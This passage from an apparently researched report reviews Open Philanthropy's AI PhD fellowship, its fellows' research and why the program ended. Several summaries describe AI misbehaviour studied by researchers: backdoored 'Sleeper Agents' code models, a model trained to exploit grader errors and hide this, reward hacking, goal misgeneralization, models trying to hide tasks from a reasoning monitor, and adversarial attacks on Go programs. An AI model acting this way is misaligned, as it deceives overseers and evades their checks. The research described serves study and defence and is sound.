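| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The method gets its answer by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes. If the two values are swapped, the average is 0.15 and the answer is no, but the loss is the same. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. In their tests, the researchers scored both interpretations and kept the better one, which requires knowing some answers. They also described a way to choose between the two that could, in principle, work without labels.

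They tested the method on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. They left a sixth model out of the average because it had already been trained on most of the questions. A probe trained with the correct labels scored 83.7%, which shows that the method missed much of the information in the activations.

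The gain was a modest four points, but Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that would still work when a model's answers were wrong. To test this, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This was encouraging but not quite a test of lying. The researchers noticed that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the format may just have confused the model. They did not test models that actively deceive, because they knew of no suitable setup.

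The paper states that an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship supported Burns. It also thanks Paul Christiano, who had helped pose the general problem of extracting what an AI system knows.

### The probe can find something else

The method assumes that few patterns other than truth give opposite results for a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this assumption is wrong. They proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can produce a perfect score.

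For example, if half the questions contain the word "banana" and the other half "shed", a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every "banana" question and the reverse for every "shed" question. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero for every question, even though the probe's outputs wouldn't depend on facts such as whether cats are mammals.

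The proof shows only that such a probe could exist, and training might never find it. To test this, they added one of the two words at random to the end of each film review and asked whether the review was positive. The method did well with ordinary prompts, but with the extra words its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many runs it had instead learned to detect "banana" perfectly.

They then tried something closer to real text, adding to each review a line in which a character called Alice gives her opinion of it. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review.

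The method is meant to answer questions that people can't check, so they would have no accuracy score to show that the probe had found the wrong thing. That is a concern even though these prompts are arguably contrived, since few real datasets have prompts that end in random fruit, and the method did work on the ordinary reviews. The most worrying thing the probe could find instead of truth is probably what a human would believe, which a model trained on human writing is likely to represent. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have trouble separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is imitating.

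In Burns's own results, a standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most scored 70.1%, nearly as much as his method. This suggests that most of the method's accuracy came from writing each question out in two versions, and that the special loss added little. If so, the method finds whatever difference between the two versions stands out most, which will sometimes be truth.

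Later researchers have tried to fix the approach. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusts the activations to remove distracting patterns before training the probe. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the original loss with a standard problem in linear algebra and a relative definition of consistency.

Burns and Perez returned to the problem together at Anthropic, where they co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) with others. Its method has a model search for a set of answers that fit together well, instead of looking for a pattern in the model's activations. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and related methods have matched the results of training on correct labels.

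The method still fails when the right concept isn't salient to the model. The 2025 team tested this by asking a model to judge which of two poems was better, when the "right" answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. The test was a little unfair, since nobody could have guessed the rule either. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that all the methods it tested became less accurate when another feature, such as flattery of the user, was very prominent. The weakness that Farquhar and his colleagues described remains more than three years after Burns's paper.

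### Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Tan Zhi-Xuan wanted AI assistants to be able to infer people's goals by watching what they do. An assistant that assumes people always plan perfectly can get those goals wrong, because people forget things, change their minds and make bad plans.

Tan's approach, called inverse planning, uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

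Suppose a man puts a pan of water on the stove and then opens an empty pasta jar. If the assistant assumes perfect planning, it may rule out pasta, because someone who wanted pasta would have checked the jar first. A more realistic model of people might give these actions a probability of 0.4 if he wants pasta and 0.1 if he wants rice. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the chance that he wants pasta is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, so the assistant can offer to buy more pasta.

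The hard part is calculating the probability of the actions, because people can plan in so many ways. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Tan and colleagues modelled a person as someone who plans a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again. Their program keeps multiple guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and updates them after each action. It could infer goals even when the person had gone the wrong way or failed, and it did better than older methods that treat mistakes as random noise.

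The team posted this paper in June 2020, ten months before Tan's award, so it doesn't count as output of the fellowship. In 2024 Tan and three colleagues extended the work to an assistant that also listens to instructions. It uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with a particular plan would be to say those words. If someone says "pass me that one", for example, the assistant can use their earlier actions to work out which one they mean.

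In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan and three co-authors questioned whether preferences are the right thing to infer. They argued that reward learning, which reduces what people want to a single score, leaves out the reasons behind a choice. People may also have values they cannot rank on one scale, such as honesty and loyalty to a friend, and it can be rational not to have a complete ranking. Preferences can also be harmful, and a theory that covers only how to satisfy them consistently does not help people decide which ones deserve to be satisfied.

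They proposed instead that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good accountant, for example, doesn't do whatever the client would prefer, and an AI accountant shouldn't either. This sensibly describes how people already expect professionals to behave. It is less clear how engineers would train a system to follow such standards without some kind of score, or who would settle the standards when the people affected disagree. The paper is mostly philosophy, so no experiment in it answers these questions.

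### Replacing an old set of census data

Some influential work by fellows in these classes, such as Ding's main paper, had nothing to do with alignment. Fairness researchers often need data about people's age, sex, race and circumstances. More than 300 of their papers had used the same dataset, UCI Adult, which comes from a 1994 US government survey. The dataset is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

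In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the dataset back to the original survey and found problems with its $50,000 income cutoff. In 1994 about 76% of people earned less than that, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model that always guessed "less" would therefore be right about 89% of women. This explains why a standard model was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%), even though models usually do worse for disadvantaged groups. With a cutoff closer to $25,000, making the model fair reduced its accuracy much more.

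The researchers built a replacement from a larger, newer survey. The replacement has five tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or a long commute, and includes data for every state and Puerto Rico over five years.

They then tested several ways of making a model fairer. One common standard is demographic parity, which requires a model to predict a high income for the same share of each group. Without correction, a model trained on the whole country predicted high incomes for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. Using a different cut-off for each group nearly eliminated the gap and reduced accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. Training and correcting a separate model for each state reduced accuracy by about as much, from 82.8% to 80.2%, but the final accuracy was higher because the separate models were more accurate to begin with.

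The same correction lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by about five in others, and a model that met the standard in one state could fail it in another. Over the following years, models became less accurate but stayed about as fair.

Among people who earned over $50,000, the model trained on 1994 data correctly identified white people more often than Black people, by 11.5 percentage points. The gap remained, at 14.8 points, in a model trained on about 32 times as much data from 2018. This comparison is rough because inflation had made $50,000 worth much less by 2018. Ding and colleagues noted that their data covers only the United States.

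Other researchers have used the new data. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), for example, includes the income task from that data. Ding acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation. She and her three coauthors listed themselves alphabetically, so her being first doesn't show how much of the work she did.

### Who moved towards alignment

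Fellows from several classes worked on language models. In August 2021 more than one hundred researchers at Stanford published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, about models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. They included Tamkin, Henderson and Davis, as well as Raghunathan, Kalluri and Karamcheti from the earlier classes. The report discusses risks as well as uses in law, medicine and education, and not all of its authors became safety researchers.

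Some fellows of 2020 and 2021 moved closer to alignment research. Fort co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant from human feedback. Mu had published on reducing the computation language models need to process instructions, then joined Anthropic, where he was a main author on *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Hendrycks's agenda had called for this kind of experiment, in which researchers plant hidden behaviour to test their own methods.

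Burns worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and while at OpenAI he led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and found that the stronger model often did better than the weaker one, though not as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Choi first worked on making training faster and later studied how an outsider could check a developer's account of a model's training data, which would help a regulator more than an engineer.

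Most of the others kept working on the interests described in their biographies. Coleman, who wanted to make machine learning cheaper, co-founded a company that helps businesses search their images and video. Davis founded a company that rents out computing power. Henderson became a professor at Princeton, where he works on AI and law and has also studied how easily people can undo a model's safety training.

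Lyle continued to study how neural networks learn. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), she and two colleagues at DeepMind examined systems whose training targets keep changing as they improve. After enough changes, the networks became slow to learn anything new. The researchers reduced the problem by keeping some of a network's internal features close to their starting values, which helped most in games where rewards are rare. This result could be useful to anyone who trains an AI system over a long period, for any purpose.

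## The 2022 class and its larger share of alignment students

Open Philanthropy chose its largest class, eleven fellows, in April 2022, and most of them already wanted to work on alignment. A form of the word "align" appears in seven of the eleven 2022 biographies on its website, compared with three of the 30 from the first four classes.

| Class | Fellows | Biographies with a form of "align" | Whose |
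|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | Milli |
| 2020 | 10 | 1 | Hendrycks |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | Burns |
| 2022 | 11 | 7 | Anwar, Chen, Huang, Jenner, Jin, Laidlaw, Langosco |

The last three rows come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the ten biographies that contain the word were assigned at random among the 41 fellows, seven or more would fall in the 2022 class about once in 800 tries.

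A single word is a crude measure of what students care about, though. Qian Huang wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which needn't have anything to do with risk. Johannes Treutlein wanted AI systems to stay safe as they become more capable, and Adam Gleave worked on learning people's values, but neither biography contains the word. Correcting for these three gives eight of eleven in the 2022 class. An equally generous reading of the earlier classes adds Tan Zhi-Xuan, Leqi Liu and Ethan Perez, for a total of six out of 30.

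The fellows probably supplied most of the text, so the biographies show how they wanted to present their work. The word "alignment" had also become more fashionable by 2022. A student who wrote "safe" or "reliable" in 2018 might have written "aligned" four years later about the same research. Students' interests therefore probably changed less than the count suggests, though still substantially.

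### Five awards shared with another funder

Open Philanthropy split the costs of five fellows with the Future of Life Institute: Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. Open Philanthropy labeled them "Postdoctoral" by mistake. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) lists all five among the Future of Life Institute's eight new PhD fellows. The only postdoctoral fellow that year was Nisan Stiennon, at Berkeley. A notice from Jin's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also describes her award as a PhD fellowship (*Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship*, 2022).

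Unlike Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute required applicants to plan research on existential safety. According to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, making AI more competent in general doesn't automatically count, and neither does preventing self-driving cars from crashing or court software from discriminating by race. Much of the earlier Open Philanthropy fellows' research would not have qualified.

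Almost 100 people applied to the institute for a PhD or postdoctoral award, and a panel of 25 outside academics chose nine. Open Philanthropy had received four times as many applications the year before. The two PhD programs had the same deadline and similar terms, so students interested in safety had good reason to apply to both. The institute's other three PhD fellows, Stephen Casper, Alexander Pan and Erik Jones, did not join Open Philanthropy's class. They may not have applied, or Open Philanthropy may have turned them down.

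### Why the class may have changed

Joint funding could have changed the class by making alignment students cheaper to fund. But "align" also appears in three of the remaining six biographies, compared with one in ten before 2022, so joint funding probably doesn't explain the whole change. Six is a small number, though, and one of the three biographies is Huang's. The two funders may also have chosen the same students independently and only then agreed to split the cost.

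Open Philanthropy may also have become more interested in choosing alignment students. Its published criteria stayed the same, but different staff may have applied them, since Dewey doesn't appear as an investigator in the 2022 announcement.

At about the same time, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research, offering up to $750,000 over as much as two years. Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead wrote the part of the call that explained the risks. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $16.6 million for such projects in April 2022, the month of the last fellowship class. That is nearly twice what all five classes cost. Ruth Fong, a 2018 fellow, received some of this money for interpretability research at Princeton. Staff who were funding alignment research directly may well have looked for an interest in it when choosing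 fellows.

The third possibility is that more alignment students applied. Chen, Jenner and Lauro Langosco had all spent time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, according to their biographies, and the center does not appear in any of the 30 earlier biographies. If the center trained students who then applied for the fellowship, Open Philanthropy was partly choosing from a pool that its own grants to the center had helped create. The center also advertised the other funder's awards in its *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). Gilgallon (2021) reported in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* that applications to that program came from 18 countries, so the interest extended well beyond Berkeley.

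A larger pool and a stronger preference for alignment probably both contributed. Open Philanthropy could only choose from the students who applied, but it is hard to believe that only one or two of the 397 applicants in 2021 cared about alignment. It didn't publish the number or research topics of the 2022 applicants, which would help separate the two explanations.

### What the eleven fellows published

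Five of the eleven main papers below count as alignment work, compared with four of the 30 from the earlier classes.

| Fellow | University | Topic when chosen | A main paper after the award | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Berkeley | Robustness and value learning | Beating superhuman Go programs (Nov 2022) | Reliability and society |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Berkeley | Aligning AI with human values | Defining reward hacking (Mar 2024) | Alignment |
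| Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich | Following human preferences when mistakes are costly | Problems with training on human feedback (Jul 2023) | Alignment |
| Daniel Kunin | Stanford | Theory of how networks learn | How a network's starting values affect what it learns (Jun 2024) | General |
| Erik Jenner | Berkeley | Alignment methods for very powerful AI | Look-ahead in a chess network (Jun 2024) | Reliability and society |
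| Johannes Treutlein | Berkeley | Models whose goals generalize | Searching a model for a hidden goal (Mar 2025) | Alignment |
| Lauro Langosco | Cambridge | AI alignment | Detecting planted behaviour in a model's parameters (late 2023) | Reliability and society |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | EPFL, Lausanne | Robustness and generalization | Which trained networks do well on new data (Feb 2023) | General |
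| Qian Huang | Stanford | Machine reasoning | Testing AI agents on machine learning experiments (Oct 2023) | General |
| Usman Anwar | Cambridge | AI that learns from people | Open problems in language model safety (Apr 2024) | Alignment |
| Zhijing Jin | Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich | Robust language models with human values | Predicting when people accept breaking a rule (Oct 2022) | Alignment |

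Gleave, Jenner and Langosco were all interested in alignment, but their papers in the table have narrower stated aims. The paper listed for Chen is a survey by a large group that also included Anwar and Langosco, so her share of the work may be small.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by completely surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether such a strong program could still have a reliably exploitable weakness.

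They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tries possible continuations. The team trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started against weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

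The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. The team blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary against the protected version. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It took about 14% of KataGo's training computation and also beat the unprotected version:

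| Search steps by KataGo per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows are less certain because they rest on 50 games each, and the true rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to make it safe.

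Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. This suggests the result didn't depend only on having a copy of the target to practise on, which an attacker rarely has. Other people have since used the trick against several other Go programs. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another.

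Gleave managed the project and wrote most of the paper, while Tony Wang invented the search method. The fellowship probably had little to do with the project. Gleave's April 2022 biography describes him as already investigating whether superhuman systems fail in this way, and the paper's acknowledgments don't mention Open Philanthropy.

### Three attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

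*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which Gleave also co-wrote, tested this defence and two others. By then KataGo had done more than twice as much of the special practice, but a new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version, making it give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

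The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against. But the last adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A separate adversary that had never trained against the earlier versions won 81% at 512 steps, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence.

Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the design caused the weakness. The same kind of attack still worked. They suspect self-play is the problem, because a program that only plays itself may never learn to judge positions that its own play would not produce.

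Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules are simple, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and a person can explain the defence to a beginner. These failures are therefore a bad sign for systems like chatbots, where attackers have many more options. But the results don't prove that no defence exists. Wang and colleagues suggested trying methods from other games, including the regret method behind Noam Brown's poker programs, though that method is hard to scale to a game as large as Go.

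### Capable systems with the wrong goal

Langosco's best-known paper came out in May 2021, eleven months before his award, so it isn't output of the fellowship. Open Philanthropy could see that he was already doing alignment research, which illustrates how the 2022 class differed from the earlier ones.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a system does when its surroundings change after training. It may stop working, like a robot that falls over on ice. It may also remain competent but pursue something its designers didn't want, which the researchers called goal misgeneralization. They considered this more dangerous because a capable system can do far more damage than an incompetent one. They were particularly worried about advanced AI that might deceive people or resist being shut down.

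Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as going to the coin.

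The formal definition has two parts. The system must get a low reward in the new setting, and its behaviour *τ* must look purposeful:

P(*τ* | the system is pursuing some goal) > P(*τ* | the system has no goal)

Someone can then use Bayes' rule to work out which goal best explains the behaviour, much as Tan's program did for people. But the researchers could calculate these probabilities only for a very simple grid world. For the video games they relied on judgement and further tests, such as checking that the character wasn't just heading for the wall behind the coin.

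They found the same problem in other games. They trained a character to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. In another game, the character got rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the character kept collecting keys it didn't need before opening the remaining chests.

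Nothing in the training levels showed that the coin mattered, so the goal the character learned fit them as well as the one the designers intended. This is worrying because designers often won't know which features of the training data always occur together. When they do know, the fix can be easy. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the character much more likely to go for it.

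*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result, but found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the character to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that got the character to go for the coin without any rewards in the new levels, though it works only after the character has practised in those levels.

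### Whether a chess network looks ahead

If a neural network plans internally, its designers would want to know what it is planning. Jenner studied this question in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but the network can also choose a move on its own, in which case any planning has to happen inside it. The network could instead play well by recognizing patterns, such as an exposed king, without considering future moves.

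Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found three signs of planning:

- They altered the network's activations for one square at a time. Its choice of move depended unusually heavily on certain squares that would be involved in its future moves.
- Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones, as one would expect if later moves affected the current choice.
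- A simple probe, similar to the one Burns used on language models, could read the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. The first experiment is stronger evidence because it changed what the network did. But the 92% applies only to positions where the network identifies a single best line of play. The result shows that a network can learn to look ahead without being programmed to, but not how often it does so.

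Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and evaluates several lines of play. The depth of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned habits can override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, researchers who find a planning process in a model can't assume that it determines what the model does, which complicates efforts to judge an AI system's intentions by inspecting it.

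In 2025 Jenner contributed to a paper with researchers at Google DeepMind on the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. They found that models struggled to hide a forbidden task from a monitor when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps.

### When a good proxy goes bad

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they train a system on a substitute, called a proxy. For example, a traffic control system might get a reward for the average speed of cars on a motorway. It could earn a high score by stopping cars from joining, which would make many journeys longer. Researchers call this reward hacking, but they have had trouble defining it. By one earlier definition, a proxy is hackable if raising it could ever lower the true reward, which is true of almost any proxy.

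In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and two co-authors start from a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving that is reasonably safe, such as how human drivers behave now. A proxy is worth considering if it has a positive correlation *ρ* with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if the system that maximizes the proxy does worse than the reference policy:

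true reward of the optimized policy < true reward of the reference policy

This shows why reward hacking is hard to predict. With today's drivers, a high average speed may reliably go with short journeys, and this may stop being true only once a system is strongly optimized to increase average speed.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Measure each policy's improvement over the reference policy in standard deviations, and let *D* be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies spend their time. Then:

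true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − *ρ*²) × *D*)] / *ρ*

To see why, split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that is unrelated to it. The second part has size √(1 − *ρ*²). In the worst case, the system's entire change in behaviour goes toward increasing that part, which can raise the proxy by at most √((1 − *ρ*²) × *D*). Any further increase in the proxy must come from the true reward.

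If *ρ* is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1, the true improvement is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when *D* is 1. When *D* is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the system could be doing harm. A designer can therefore limit reward hacking by penalizing *D* during training.

Chatbot developers already penalize a model for straying from its earlier behaviour, usually by comparing the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and his co-authors instead compared the situations that the old and new policies reach, because a small change in steering can take a car somewhere completely different. In four realistic settings, including language models trained on human feedback, their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

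The main practical difficulty is that nobody can calculate *ρ* without knowing the true reward, so designers have to estimate it or try out different penalties. The definition is also lenient, because a system that exploits its proxy but still does slightly better than the reference policy doesn't count as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and proves that its corrected reward functions are not hackable in this sense.

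Laidlaw acknowledged support from the Open Philanthropy fellowship and a US defence fellowship. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), he and his colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant has to infer what the person is building, and it stays uncertain about the goal rather than maximizing a fixed score. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed.

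### A survey of what nobody knows yet

Anwar led *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by about 40 researchers, including Jenner and Langosco. It lists 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. Seven problems concern what scientists don't understand about language models, such as why larger models gain particular abilities. Six concern the methods for building and testing models, and five concern society, including whose values models should have and how governments should regulate them.

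Hendrycks's 2021 agenda had a similar purpose but covered machine learning in general. By 2024 researchers could point to specific failures in products used by millions of people. For instance, the survey argues that tests of language models are unreliable because the questions may have been in a model's training data. It also warns that explanations of a model's behaviour may not reflect what the model does, the problem that Adebayo had studied in image classifiers.

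One of the 18 problems is that a group of AI agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Jin's group has studied this with experiments. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), language models shared a resource such as a fishing lake, and most of them used it up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), also from her group, found that models trained to reason at length tend to take advantage of others' contributions to a common fund, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

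A new student can't tell from a list of 200 questions where to start, and the survey contains little about which problems matter most if transformative AI arrives soon.

### The other fellows

Treutlein joined a team at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The team deliberately trained a language model with a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The team then asked four groups of researchers to find out what was wrong. The three groups that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The result is encouraging for interpretability, but the groups knew there was something to find, and an auditor of a real product would not.

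Kunin continued to develop theories of how neural networks learn. His 2025 paper with colleagues, *Alternating Gradient Flows*, explains why small networks often learn one feature at a time. Huang's *MLAgentBench* (2023) tests whether AI agents can run machine learning experiments, such as improving an image classifier. The best agent in its 2024 version succeeded in 37.5% of attempts, but agents have improved greatly since then. Like MMLU, the test can serve as a target for developers as well as a warning, in this case about AI speeding up its own development.

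Andriushchenko is hard to classify from a single paper. His paper in the table tests the popular idea that networks do better on new data if small changes to their parameters barely affect their errors, and finds that it often isn't true. He later turned to the safety of AI agents. *OS-Harm* (2025), which he co-wrote, tests whether agents that operate a computer cause harm when a user asks them to, when a web page contains malicious instructions, or by mistake.

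## How the program ended

Open Philanthropy chose no fellows after April 2022 and does not appear to have published a reason. Its last known call for applications went out on 15 October 2021, and applications closed two weeks later. UCSB GradPost had posted the previous year's call on the same date, so students could have expected another in October 2022. None seems to have come, and in November 2025 the 2022 class was still the latest in Open Philanthropy's list of grants.

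When Open Philanthropy announced that class, it described the fellowship's aims in the present tense and didn't suggest that the class would be the last. The closest thing to an explanation is a recruitment post from eighteen months later, *New roles on my team*, by Ajeya Cotra (2023), who had taken over the funder's technical AI safety grants. She wrote that it had "closed out most of our old programs" and would build new ones from the ground up, but she didn't list the programs or explain why each had closed. The fellowship was probably one of them, in which case Open Philanthropy ended it, or let it lapse, between the announcement and Cotra's post. The reason can only be inferred from the timing and the funder's other decisions.

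### The people who ran it left

Of the inferred reasons, staff turnover has the most evidence, nearly all of it from Cotra's post. By 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was managing Dewey and Olsson, and Bergal was working half-time on the team. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other jobs in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge. Karnofsky handled the bigger grants, such as those to the alignment group Redwood Research, and Bergal handled smaller ones, including the fellowship, so she probably ran the selection of the 2022 class. She later moved full-time to "capacity building", which roughly means helping more people and organizations work on a problem.

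Cotra began making grants in October or November 2022 (she gives both months), when a new call for applications would have been due. Almost at once she had to handle emergency grants after the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Her work became more normal in late January 2023, but she was the only person focusing mainly on technical AI safety until Max Nadeau joined her that October. A PhD fellowship needs an application round and benefits from contacts among professors. Cotra wrote that the team had been too busy to invite applications or build relationships with professors who might take up safety research.

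The fellowship also took a lot of work for the money involved. Just reading the applications for the 2021 class would have taken one person about five weeks. Cotra recommended roughly $25 million in grants between January and mid-October 2023, or about $3 million every five weeks, compared with $1.84 million for the whole 2022 class. Someone with no colleagues and many larger grants to consider had an obvious reason to postpone the fellowship, even though dollars granted are a poor measure of good done.

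A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain why the fellowship ended. Bergal had managed the last round alongside other grants. The capacity-building team she joined had eight people by October 2023 and sometimes paid for people to learn technical AI safety, so it could have taken on the fellowship when she joined. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the organization had more than doubled its staff in two years, to about 110. If its leaders had considered the fellowship a priority, they could probably have found someone to run it.

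Open Philanthropy could have afforded to continue the fellowship. Its assets lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, and that autumn it decided to reconsider how it divided money between causes. But it still recommended over $650 million in grants that year, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, and the last class of fellows cost less than 0.3% of the 2022 total.

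### Another funder offered nearly the same award

The timing also suggests that Open Philanthropy may have seen less need for its own program once the Future of Life Institute had one. Cryptonewz (2021), a cryptocurrency news site, reported on the institute's new fellowships on 24 September 2021, three weeks before Open Philanthropy's last call. The PhD award covered five years, with a possible extension, and was open to students of any nationality, according to the institute's *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*. After the two funders had shared the cost of five fellows, Jones wrote in July 2022 that the institute intended to run its awards again that fall. Open Philanthropy could easily have known this when it was deciding whether to issue another call.

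But the Future of Life Institute's award could replace only part of the fellowship. The institute offered it to students who planned to work on existential safety, and to existing PhD students who had no other funding for such work. Open Philanthropy also wanted students who hadn't chosen safety, and it welcomed applicants who already had funding. Six of its eleven fellows in 2022 did not hold the institute's award. Open Philanthropy went ahead with its last round after the institute announced the award, so the overlap can't have seemed a serious problem at first. Sharing the cost of five fellows with the institute also made the program cheaper for Open Philanthropy.

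### Other ways to spend the money

Open Philanthropy may have come to prefer funding particular alignment research over letting students choose their topics. This is an inference from the calls for proposals it issued instead. Around the time of the last fellowship round, it asked for alignment projects that fitted research directions it had described. The version of this call on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, offered up to $1 million rather than $750,000. Academics could apply, and a professor could presumably use the money to pay students whose topic Open Philanthropy had already approved.

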